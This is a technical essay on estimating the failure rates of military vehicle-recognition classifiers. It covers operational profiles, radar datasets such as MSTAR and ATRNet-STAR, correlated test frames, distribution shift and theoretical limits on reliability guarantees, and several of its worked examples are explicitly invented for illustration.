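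A design reference mission is more helpful here because its engagements describe where the forces are and what the enemy has. An analyst could use that to estimate the likely ranges and angles of view, but without frequencies could not say how much weight to give each view.

Even if the test images were representative, a wrong label might not count as a failure. Army testers attribute each failure to a cause, using a separate document that defines failures and how to score them. According to the U.S. Army procedure, failures in developmental tests typically count against the reliability requirement if testers attribute them to the contractor's hardware or software, but typically do not if they attribute them to the crew. Suppose the recogniser labels a truck as a tank and the operator accepts the label. If the scorers call that an operator error, the recogniser's mistake does not count in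 the vehicle's reliability figure.

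## Defining the profile of a component whose inputs are images or signals

A vehicle recogniser has only one operation, labelling an image, so its profile has to describe the images it receives. There are far too many possible images to list. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values instead of the usual 256, the number of possible images would have 59,185 digits. Nearly all of them would look like static, but no simple rule separates those from the images a camera on a scout vehicle might produce.

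To get around this, engineers can group images by the conditions in which the sensor captures them, estimate the probability of each region of the space of images, or use a sample of recordings in place of the profile.

### Operating conditions of target, sensor and environment

Target-recognition researchers have worked with lists of operating conditions since the 1990s. Much of this work came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. The radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, but the picture of a tank can change a great deal when the tank turns or the radar views it from a steeper angle.

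*Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) sorts all the factors that determine a target recogniser's input image into three sets. Class factors are the unknowns that the recogniser tries to determine, such as the vehicle's type and orientation. Known factors are available to the recogniser, such as the angle at which the radar points down. Noise factors are unknowns that the recogniser does not try to determine, such as electronic noise in the detector and small details of the target like dents.

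A year later, *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) described the conditions the programme wanted its recognisers to handle. A vehicle might face in any direction, have its turret turned, carry extra equipment, be partly hidden, or differ from other vehicles of its type. The radar might point down at various angles, or ahead of or behind the aircraft's side (squint). Other work from the programme covered testing under such conditions. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) encouraged evaluators to consider how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions the designers had modelled. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) set out the programme's framework for designing, running and interpreting tests.

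*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, groups operating conditions under target, sensing and environment. The table below sorts a fairly short, invented list of conditions into these groups.

| Group | Condition | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Vehicle type | 10 |
| Target | Extra equipment (none, fuel barrels, reactive armour) | 3 |
| Target | Turret (forward, turned) | 2 |
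| Target | Direction the vehicle faces, in 45° sectors | 8 |
| Sensor | Downward viewing angle | 4 |
| Sensor | Squint angle | 3 |
| Environment | Concealment (none, partial, heavy) | 3 |
| Environment | Ground (grass, sand, mud, snow) | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 69,120 cells, each a different combination of conditions. Testers who wanted 30 demands in every cell would need more than two million. Even then, a cell with no failures would only support an upper bound of about 10% on its failure probability.

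Real data sets cover few of the possible combinations of objects and conditions. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images in the public MSTAR data. Their table has 345 cells, one for each pairing of 23 individual objects with 15 combinations of collection, scene and viewing angle, and only 67 cells contain any images. The mix also reflects what researchers wanted to study. T-72 tanks make up 39% of the images, partly because one of the data packages covers T-72 variants. A tester who ran a recogniser on the whole set would have a test profile unrelated to how often any army's vehicles appear.

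To turn a list of conditions into a profile, someone has to estimate how often each combination occurs. Separate estimates for each condition are not enough. Suppose planners expect 40% of enemy vehicles to be in snow and 30% to be half hidden. The overlap could be anything from 0% to 30%. With these invented failure rates, it matters a lot:

| Condition | Failure rate | Share if snow and hiding never coincide | Share if every hidden vehicle is in snow |
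|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 30% | 60% |
| Snow only | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Half hidden only | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Both | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall | | 9.1% | 20.2% |

Planners could be right about both the snow and the hiding and still be wrong about the failure rate by a factor of two.

### A probability density over images

Researchers at the University of Liverpool, working with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), tried to do without a list of conditions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the operational profile as a probability density over all possible inputs, which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. They want to estimate the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, which is the chance that the next input drawn from the profile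 gets the wrong label. They write it as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the density at input x, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Since nobody can check every x, they divide the input space into small cells and add up the cells instead:

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

This is the formula for R from software testing, with cells in place of operations. Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the misclassification rate in that cell.

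Their running example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a square, so it consists of only two numbers, and the classifier has to assign it to one of two classes. The method has four steps.

1. Choose the cell size. Every point in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells must be smaller than the gap between the classes. From the closest points with different labels, the researchers estimate a separation of 0.004013. They make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
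2. Estimate how probable each cell is. The researchers use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every recorded point and adds up the bumps. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's area gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels.
3. Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell. The researchers draw random points from the cell, run the classifier on them and count the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, that supplies the right answer. If the cell is empty, they take whichever label the classifier itself gives most often. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, they assume the worst and set λᵢ to 1.
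4. Multiply and add. The researchers also combine the uncertainties of the two sets of estimates to get an upper bound on the pmi.

They applied the method to the Siemens points, two other sets of synthetic points, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

| Data set | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimated pmi |
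|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the profile. In the Siemens example, inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate. For MNIST, weighting cuts the estimate by about two thirds. Weighting barely changes the estimate for CIFAR-10, because the estimated profile is nearly flat. The estimates for both image classifiers are higher than their test error, because the method also tests them on slightly altered versions of the images.

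The result for the sparse points is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error is already a fair estimate of the pmi, and it is nearly ten times the method's figure. The empty cells may explain this gap. Suppose the classifier mislabels 80% of the points in an empty cell. The majority vote then picks the wrong label as the correct one, and the method records a misclassification rate of 20%. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, but they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. They suggest paying people to label such regions, once there is a way to detect them.

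The printed upper bounds may also be too low. For the Siemens points, the 97.5% bound is given as 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This agrees with the formula only if the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations. If it holds variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

The method is much harder to apply to images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The researchers therefore train a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, and estimate the profile from the compressed data. They used 8 numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, testing these cells one at a time would take about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

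In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method by testing a random sample of small regions and weighting each by its estimated probability. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and on a real ground robot that must recognise five traffic signs. On both, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images in small ways that tend to fool the model.

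| | Score after ordinary training | Score after adversarial training | Effect on estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | 0.92 | 0.85 | Better |
| Ground robot | 0.99 | 0.80 | Possibly worse |

The score is mean average precision on test images, a common measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1. A developer who looked only at this score would choose ordinary training both times. The reliability estimates favoured adversarial training for the underwater vehicle, whose detector became more resistant to small disturbances and lost little accuracy. The robot's detector lost too much accuracy, with its score for one-way signs falling from 0.99 to 0.52.

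Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and concede that one of them, that the estimates for different cells are independent, is hard to justify in practice. The most important assumption for military use is that the data set represents the operational profile. Developers often collect roughly equal numbers of images of each class because they do not know the future profile. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this by adding simulated images, using data from similar products, or asking experts how to weight the images, though the experts would still have to guess what the war will look like.

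An enemy can also break the assumption that nearby images share the same correct label. A good decoy looks almost exactly like a tank, so images of the two could fall in the same cell even though their correct labels differ. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a related paper on finding likely errors, covers only natural disturbances, on the grounds that attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

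### A sample of recorded operational data

Testers can avoid both the list and the density by recording the sensor's input in service. Conditions will appear in the recordings roughly as often as they occur in service, so testers don't have to name them or estimate their frequencies. They label a random sample, count the failures, and calculate k/n and its upper bound as usual. Labelling is expensive, and Dong and colleagues cite two methods for choosing which recordings to label so that testers can label fewer.

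An army has no recordings of a future war. Dong and colleagues think reliability assessment is easier for self-driving cars, because their developers have data from millions of miles on the road. A car company can also expect next year's traffic to look much like this year's. An army can record exercises or use footage from a war fought by others, but it then has to argue that the new war will be similar to what was recorded.

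Equipment that saves only some of its images can also distort the sample. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor. The recogniser misses 200 of them and mislabels another 40, so its failure rate is 24%. If the system saves only the images in which the recogniser found something, the testers will receive 800 images with 40 failures, a rate of 5%, because the images of the 200 missed vehicles were not saved.

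Even a complete recording can lack a rare condition. By the rule of three, a condition that never appears in 1,000 independent recordings could still make up 0.3% of demands. If those recordings come from only ten convoys, it could easily make up far more, because vehicles in the same convoy share the same weather, road and camera angle. Correct labels are also hard to obtain. Staff on a test range know which vehicle they parked where, but in a war it may take days to identify a blurred shape, and some shapes may never be identified.

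### Operating envelopes and operational design domains

An operating envelope and an operational profile both describe conditions, but an envelope sets only their limits and doesn't include how often each condition occurs. The same is true of the operational design domain, a similar term that engineers of self-driving cars use for the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. Keydel and colleagues' list of extended operating conditions is an envelope in this sense.

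Wise and colleagues give an example of one envelope with several profiles. Their problem set, for recognisers that keep learning after deployment, has ten "missions" of 120 radar images each. The "target-rich" and "target-poor" missions use the same set of T-72s, the same kinds of background clutter and the same confuser, an object that a recogniser might take for a target. Only the proportions differ, with targets making up 60% of images in the target-rich mission and 30% in the target-poor one. Researchers are not supposed to give the recogniser these proportions, which is realistic.

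Suppose a recogniser misses 20% of targets and reports a target in 5% of the other images. It should fail on 14% of images in the target-rich mission and on 9.5% in the target-poor one. A specification of "T-72s among natural and man-made clutter" would fit both missions and give no reason to expect different failure rates.

The invented recogniser was also tested and used in war within the same operating envelope, but its failure rate was 4.1% in the test and 16.0% in the war. An envelope is still useful because users can learn from it when not to rely on the recogniser, for example in fog if nobody designed or tested it for fog. A programme office that reports success "across the operating envelope" should also report how many demands came from each part of the envelope.

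### Identical records and different failure rates

Another weakness of lists of conditions is that two tests can match on every listed condition and still produce very different results. In an invented example, two teams test the same infrared recogniser at night and log the same conditions: T-72 tanks, side view, 800 metres, open grass, 10°C, clear sky. Each team presents 1,000 vehicles. The first records 53 failures and the second records 274.

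Neither team logged how long the tanks' engines had been off. The first team's crews drove the tanks into position just before filming, so 95% of demands showed a hot engine. The second team filmed tanks that had mostly been standing since the afternoon, and only 10% of its demands showed a hot engine. The recogniser fails on 4% of tanks with hot engines and 30% of tanks with cold ones:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

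0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.4%

Weighting the results by the recorded conditions would not help, because all 2,000 demands belong to the same stratum. A stratum's failure rate is an average over everything that varies inside it, so each stratum has its own profile, which can change unnoticed. The phone company whose customers called unusual countries had the same problem with "international" bills.

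Engine temperature was a noise factor here, in the terminology of Ross and colleagues (1995). Testers can record such a factor even if the recogniser will never have its value. They can ask the crew when the engine stopped, just as they can note which way a tank faces even though the recogniser has to estimate it.

The public MSTAR data have hidden factors too. For nine of the 11 types of object, every image shows the same individual object. All 572 images of a T-62 show the same tank, with the same dents, so a failure rate for "T-62" from these images is a failure rate for that one tank. The data also come from two collections, one in Alabama in September 1995 and one in Florida in November 1996. Wise and colleagues assumed that the collection was not a significant operating condition and ignored it when they divided up the data. They may be right, since both collections used the same radar,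 but the soil and plants around the vehicles could easily have differed. Their tables list the two collections separately, so a researcher could compare failure rates on similar vehicles in each.

A density over images has an advantage here because hot and cold engines look different in infrared, so their images should fall in different cells even if nobody recorded the temperature. An analyst who compared the two teams' images might notice that the second team's images fall where the first team had hardly any data. That would reveal the change in profile, but not the failure rate for cold engines. The comparison might miss the change if the compression discards the relevant detail. Dong and colleagues found that their auto-encoder kept the main features of objects and blurred the background, which is harmless unless the background confuses the recogniser.

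Testers who rely on strata cannot split them by everything. Each extra factor with two values doubles the number of cells, so adding engine temperature to the radar list above would take it from 69,120 to 138,240. They need to know which factors are worth it. For a factor with two values, the earlier formula for the error from a wrong profile reduces to the change in share multiplied by the difference in failure rate. For engine temperature, this is

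(0.90 − 0.05) × (30% − 4%) = 22.1 percentage points

The camera's serial number might change completely between test and war without affecting failures, while a thick coat of mud might cause many failures but be equally common in both. Testers can estimate a condition's effect on failures with a small experiment, such as filming the same tank hot and cold. To estimate how much more or less common the condition is in war, they could ask soldiers who have recently been in combat what a test range gets wrong.

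They can also look for factors that nobody thought of. Suppose a stratum has 500 demands on Monday with 10 failures and 500 on Tuesday with 40. If the demands are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so something that nobody recorded probably changed between the two days. They can also compare sites, crews and individual vehicles. But these comparisons can reveal only factors that varied during the test. If every crew on every day had driven its tank into place just before filming, no comparison would have shown the effect of doing so.

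It therefore makes sense to record many more factors than the strata use. Noting the time, the site, the vehicle's serial number and when its engine stopped takes little effort. If cold engines turn out to matter once the war begins, analysts can use these records to regroup the old results in an afternoon.

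## Why a confidence bound may not survive a change of conditions

A tester who reports with 95% confidence that the invented recogniser fails on no more than 5.3% of vehicles assumes four things: the test demands are a random sample from the profile of interest, they are independent of one another, the component in service is the one tested, and the tester knows the correct answer for every demand. If any of these is false, the spreadsheet still returns 5.3%, but the tester can no longer claim 95% confidence in that bound.

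Engineers who test nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, use the same statistics and can defend the premises fairly well. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes the engineers' method, starting from the assumptions listed in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. At Sizewell B, a British power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence. About 4,600 demands without a failure would have been enough. Every premise is harder to defend for someone testing recognisers.

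| Premise | Nuclear protection system | Vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Demands are a random sample from the profile of interest | Engineers list the events that should cause a shutdown and estimate how often each occurs | The profile belongs to a future war |
| Demands are independent | The system resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state | Neighbouring video frames show the same vehicle in the same light |
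| The component is unchanged | If engineers correct the software, they repeat the whole test | Developers often retrain a model after a test |
| The correct answers are known | Every simulated event should shut down the reactor | People label the images and sometimes get them wrong |

If developers retrain the model, the 41 failures are evidence about the old model only. Suppose they see the six failures in snow, add 500 snow images to the training data and train the model again. Training adjusts coefficients that the model uses for every image, so the new model might do better in snow and worse at night.

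The effect of labelling mistakes depends on whether the recogniser makes the same ones. If labellers mislabel 20 vehicles that the recogniser gets right, the testers will record 20 failures that never happened. But if labellers and recogniser both mistake the same 20 half-hidden tanks for trucks, the testers will record 20 failures as successes. If they counted 41 failures, the true number would then be 61, a rate of 6.1%, which is already above the bound. Shared mistakes are quite likely, because a tank that is hard for a model to recognise is often hard for people too.

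### Frames from the same video

IEC 61508 requires tests to be independent "with respect to the cause of a failure". Resetting a protection system between tests helps because earlier inputs might otherwise affect its next response. Resetting a recogniser that labels one image at a time would not help, because it has no memory of earlier frames. Its failures are correlated because the frames show the same scene.

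Suppose testers film 50 video sequences and take 20 frames from each, so they have 1,000 frames. They score each frame as a demand, and 41 fail. Suppose also that failures within a sequence have a correlation of 0.5. If one frame fails, another frame from the same sequence will then fail with probability

0.041 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.041) ≈ 52%

instead of the 4.1% that independence would imply.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the sample size by a number called the design effect:

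1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in a sequence and ρ is the correlation between two of them. The 1 represents a frame's own random variation, and each of the other m − 1 frames adds ρ because it tends to vary in the same direction. For this test, m is 20 and ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95 independent frames. Treating the result as roughly 4 failures in 95 raises the upper bound from 5.3% to about 9%.

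Longer videos would add little information. With 200 frames from each sequence, the testers would have 10,000 frames, but these would be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones. Filming another 50 sequences of 20 frames each would bring the effective sample size to about 190. The true figure may be lower, since sequences filmed on one weekend with the same three tanks probably resemble each other too.

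For software whose successive inputs are correlated, Littlewood and Strigini recommend the simpler approach of making a whole trajectory, such as a mission or a single manoeuvre, the unit of testing. Each of the recogniser's sequences would then count as one demand, and a demand might count as a failure if the recogniser labelled fewer than 15 of its 20 frames correctly. The testers would have 50 demands and would not need to estimate the correlation within sequences. Dong and colleagues assume in their definition of the misclassification rate that successive inputs are independent, which is doubtful for an underwater vehicle whose camera repeatedly records the same pipe as the vehicle approaches it.

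### A larger sample from the wrong profile

Testers can make up for correlated frames by filming more sequences, but that doesn't correct a wrong mix of conditions. Suppose the testers of the invented recogniser get a larger budget, keep the same mix of desert, summer, night and snow, and see the same failure rate.

| Test demands | Failures | 95% upper bound | Expected failure rate in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
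| 1,000 | 41 | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 | 410 | 4.4% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 4,100 | 4.2% | 16.0% |

The bound approaches 4.1%, the failure probability for demands that are 60% desert and 2% snow. That would be the right number for a war with that mix. For the war in the example, the largest test gives the most misleading bound, and people would probably trust it most.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) say that testers cannot use the ordinary bound if the test and operational profiles differ. They derive a replacement for tests without failures. If the system is as likely to fail on each class of demand as before and only the mix of classes changes, a safe bound is the ordinary one multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in the test.

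Their worked example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. One class has six of the tests, or 0.2%. If its share rises by 10 percentage points, to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4.0%, about forty times as high. (The formula gives 5.1%, because it is slightly too cautious for such a small class.) The bound rises so far because six successes are weak evidence, since a system that fails 39% of the time on that class still has a 5% chance of passing six tests in a row.

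If the invented recogniser had passed all 1,000 of its tests, the ordinary upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.3%. Snow's share of demands rises 20 times, from 2% in testing to 40% in the war, so the wartime bound would be about 6%. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of relevant tests. Only 50 of the 1,000 tests fit the wartime mix: all 20 in snow, 15 at night, 10 in temperate summer and 5 in the desert.

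### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data in testing and the data in use. Researchers distinguish several kinds by what changes and what stays the same. In the usual notation, x is the input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not, so P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a unit might train its recogniser in the desert and then move to a snowy country. The images look different, but the correct label for a tank is still "tank". The invented recogniser's move from the test range to the war is also an example.

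In label shift, the share of each class, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose an army hides its tanks after a week of heavy losses and keeps driving its trucks. The tanks still in view look the same as before, but they now make up one visible vehicle in a hundred instead of one in two.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same appearance means something different. A recogniser that marks enemy vehicles may have learned that every T-72 is hostile. If an ally with T-72s joins the war, the correct label for some T-72s changes even though they look the same. Decoys have the same effect. If the enemy puts out one inflatable tank for each real one, an outline that always belonged to a real tank in the test belongs to one only half the time in the war.

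Real wars mix all of these changes, which are not always easy to separate. If tanks become rarer, for instance, a blurred shape that could be a tank or a truck is more likely to be a truck, so label shift also changes the best answer for ambiguous images. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) separates the causes by bounding the difference between two error rates by a sum of two terms, one for the change in class shares and one for the change in how the classifier errs within each class.

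Label shift can greatly reduce precision without raising the overall failure rate, because precision falls as targets become rarer. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of tanks and mislabels 5% of other vehicles as tanks, and neither rate changes during the war. Each row below describes 10,000 vehicles.

| Tanks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall failure rate |
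|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 5.1% |

Precision falls, but so does the overall failure rate, because most vehicles are now trucks and the recogniser is better at trucks. An upper bound of 8% from the original test would still hold, but it would be little help in deciding whether to fire at the next alarm.

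### The total variation limit

One guarantee holds for any component and any change of profile. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of cases. The demands on which a recogniser fails are one such set. Its probability in the war therefore cannot exceed its probability in the test by more than this distance:

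wartime failure probability ≤ test failure probability + total variation distance

In the running example, assume that only the mix of the four conditions changes. Night infrared grows from 13% to 30% of demands, and snow from 2% to 40%. Together they grow from 15% to 70%, a gain of 55 percentage points, and no other set of conditions gains more. The distance is therefore 0.55, and the guarantee is

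4.1% + 55% ≈ 59%

(Using the upper bound of 5.3% instead of the observed rate would make it 60%.) The guarantee is valid, because the expected rate is 16.0%, but it is useless because a commander would learn only that the recogniser should get at least 41% of vehicles right. Guessing between "tank" and "truck" would get about half right.

The limit is so loose because it allows for failures in the worst possible places. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls it over-pessimistic for this reason, since a given kind of classifier may be unable to fail in such an awkward pattern. Knowing both profiles helps a little. The most harmful pattern that fits a 4.1% failure rate in the test is for the recogniser to fail on every vehicle in snow, which accounts for 2 of the 4.1 points, and to have all its other failures at night. The wartime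 failure rate would then be

40% + 30% × (2.1 / 13) ≈ 45%

which is still far too high to be useful. To get down to 16.0%, an analyst needs the separate failure rate for each condition and has to assume that these rates carry over to the war.

If the correct answers can change as well, the limit needs another term. The version in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds the average difference between the old and new correct answers. If the correct answer changed for 10% of the demands in the test profile, the limit for the recogniser would rise from 59% to 69%.

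Testers will rarely know the distance. Two collections of photographs almost never share an identical picture, so comparing pixels directly would make any two collections look completely different. Sorting the pictures into conditions makes a comparison possible, but it hides every change within a condition, such as a move from hot engines to cold ones. The true distance is therefore at least 0.55, and changes within the four conditions could make it larger.

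### Why no better guarantee follows without assumptions

It seems reasonable to hope for better than 59%, since the wartime images might look much like the test images and the army could collect thousands of them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied this situation in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. A learning method receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, and they ask which assumptions are enough to guarantee that it does well on the second.

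One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line, where the correct label is 0 for odd-numbered points and 1 for even-numbered points. Only odd-numbered points occur in training, and only even-numbered points occur in use. Every new point is next to a training point, and the spacing can be as small as one likes. This also counts as covariate shift, because no point has changed its label, but a method that learns to answer 0 gets every new point wrong.

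The proofs of their theorems compare two possible worlds that produce the same data. Suppose the army has labelled test images, plus unlabelled wartime images of vehicles under a new kind of camouflage net. The vehicles under the nets are all tanks in one world and all trucks in the other. A recogniser that misclassifies 10% of these vehicles in one world misclassifies 90% of them in the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the error is at least 50% in at least one world. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a correct labelling for which the error is at least one half, with probability at least one half, however many examples the method receives.

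Their theorems concern training, but the same argument applies to testing a finished recogniser. A bound calculated from the army's images would be the same in both worlds, because the images are the same. To be valid in both, it has to cover the larger of the two error rates, so it cannot be below 50%.

Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions:

- the correct answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift);
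- the old and new inputs are similar, by a measure that ignores differences too fine for the simple rules under study to pick out;
- some simple rule does well on both old and new data.

They show that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only one of the other two assumptions, either similar inputs or a rule that does well under both sets of conditions. Earlier work had shown that those two are enough together, so adding covariate shift to them is redundant. The assumption about the rule is the awkward one for an army, because checking it requires correct answers for wartime images, which the army lacks.

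Later work has found similar problems. Some developers train a model to represent images similarly in both settings, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which similar representations and a low error on the original data do not guarantee success in the new setting. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the old data do not determine the correct answers for them, and existing bounds become loose. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some cases, though, they find that most of the examples can be unlabelled, and an army could collect these by leaving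 its cameras on.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have misread this kind of hardness result, which proves only that some problems are hard and does not cover the ones that matter, those a learner could solve if the inputs had not shifted. This is a fair point. Tanks and trucks are seldom arranged like odd and even numbers, and a recogniser that has seen tanks in light snow may cope well with deeper snow. But a tester who wants to guarantee this has to justify the assumption that the coming war will be one of the easier cases.

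Researchers can get tighter bounds if they state such an assumption openly. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses a second classifier that disagrees with the first as much as possible on the new data and as little as possible on the old. The increase in disagreement from the old data to the new serves as an allowance for the shift. The bound holds if the first classifier's disagreement with the true answers increases by no more than its disagreement with the second classifier. One argument for this assumption is that the true answers are fixed, and nobody chose them to make the classifier fail. That argument is sensible for photographs of animals but less convincing in a war, where the enemy may design decoys to fool the classifier.

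### Would a varied test set be enough?

A test team might object that this applies only to narrow tests, and that if the test set includes snow, fog, night, mud and netting, the exact mix of conditions in the war should hardly matter.

This is partly right. If the testers of the invented recogniser had divided their demands equally among the four conditions, and the failure rate in each condition had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 11.5%. The distance to the wartime profile would have been 0.20, so the guarantee would have been a failure rate of at most 31.5%. That is much better than 59%, although 11.5% would be far too high an estimate for a war in the desert.

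Separate failure counts for each condition are more useful than an overall average. If each condition keeps its failure rate and only the mix changes, the overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in the worst condition. In the original test, 6 failures in 20 snow demands give a 95% upper bound of about 51% for snow. The upper bounds for the other three conditions are smaller, so 51% covers any mix of the four. With 90 failures in 300 snow demands, the observed failure rate would still be 30%, but the larger sample would reduce the upper bound to about 35%.

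Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much such extra tests help when there are no failures. In their example with five classes, adding 300 tests to the class that had only six reduces the worst bound from 4.0% to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the total by half, preserves the original bound of 0.1% as long as no class's share grows by more than 10 percentage points. In the running example, the share of snow grew by 38 percentage points.

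Variety in a test set helps much less if each condition appears only once. A test set might include one image from each of 40 conditions, but a single success in fog shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability in fog is at most 95%. Hand-picked cases don't belong in a reliability estimate, though Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious exception, which is to count such a case only if the system fails on it. Under that rule, adding 500 hand-picked images to a test set could raise the estimated failure rate but never lower it.

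Even a large random sample from every listed condition covers only those conditions. It also records only what each image meant when someone labelled it. If the enemy starts using inflatable tanks a year after the test, the recogniser may label every one "tank", and the test results will include none of those failures.

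## Measured losses when conditions change

Testers cannot derive a useful limit from theory on how badly a recogniser will perform in new conditions, so they have to rely on experiments. The most detailed experiments use radar images of parked vehicles, because researchers can fly the same radar over the same vehicles in several places and at several angles. Much less is public about systems that soldiers have used, and published accounts usually give one or two percentages and say hardly anything about the test. Most of these results are accuracies, so 96% means a failure rate of 4%.

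### New places and viewing angles in radar images

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public set of radar images of vehicles. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, had a company fly a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to trucks. The vehicles stood in a city, a factory, a wood and two open areas, one sandstone and one bare soil.

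The researchers trained and tested ten recognisers. In the easiest test, they split all the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. In the other tests, they trained under one condition and tested under another. The table shows the accuracy of two recognisers, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, and the best result among the ten. Before this training, ConvNeXt had learned from ordinary photographs, and SARATR-X had learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points.

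| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency, from 9.6 to 14.6 GHz | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar wave | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 24,361 | 63.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 24,361 | 45.1% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
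| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 24,361 | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Direction the vehicle faces, from 0–60° to 60–360° | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Place, from open ground to city, factory and wood | 19,584 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The recognisers lost far more performance with a new place or a large change of viewing angle than with a new frequency or polarisation. The number of training images cannot explain this pattern. Although the harder tests had fewer than the first one, the polarisation and depression-angle tests had exactly the same number. A likelier reason is that the radar records all its polarisations in the same pass, so each image in the polarisation test has a nearly identical image in the training set, showing the same vehicle in the same spot.

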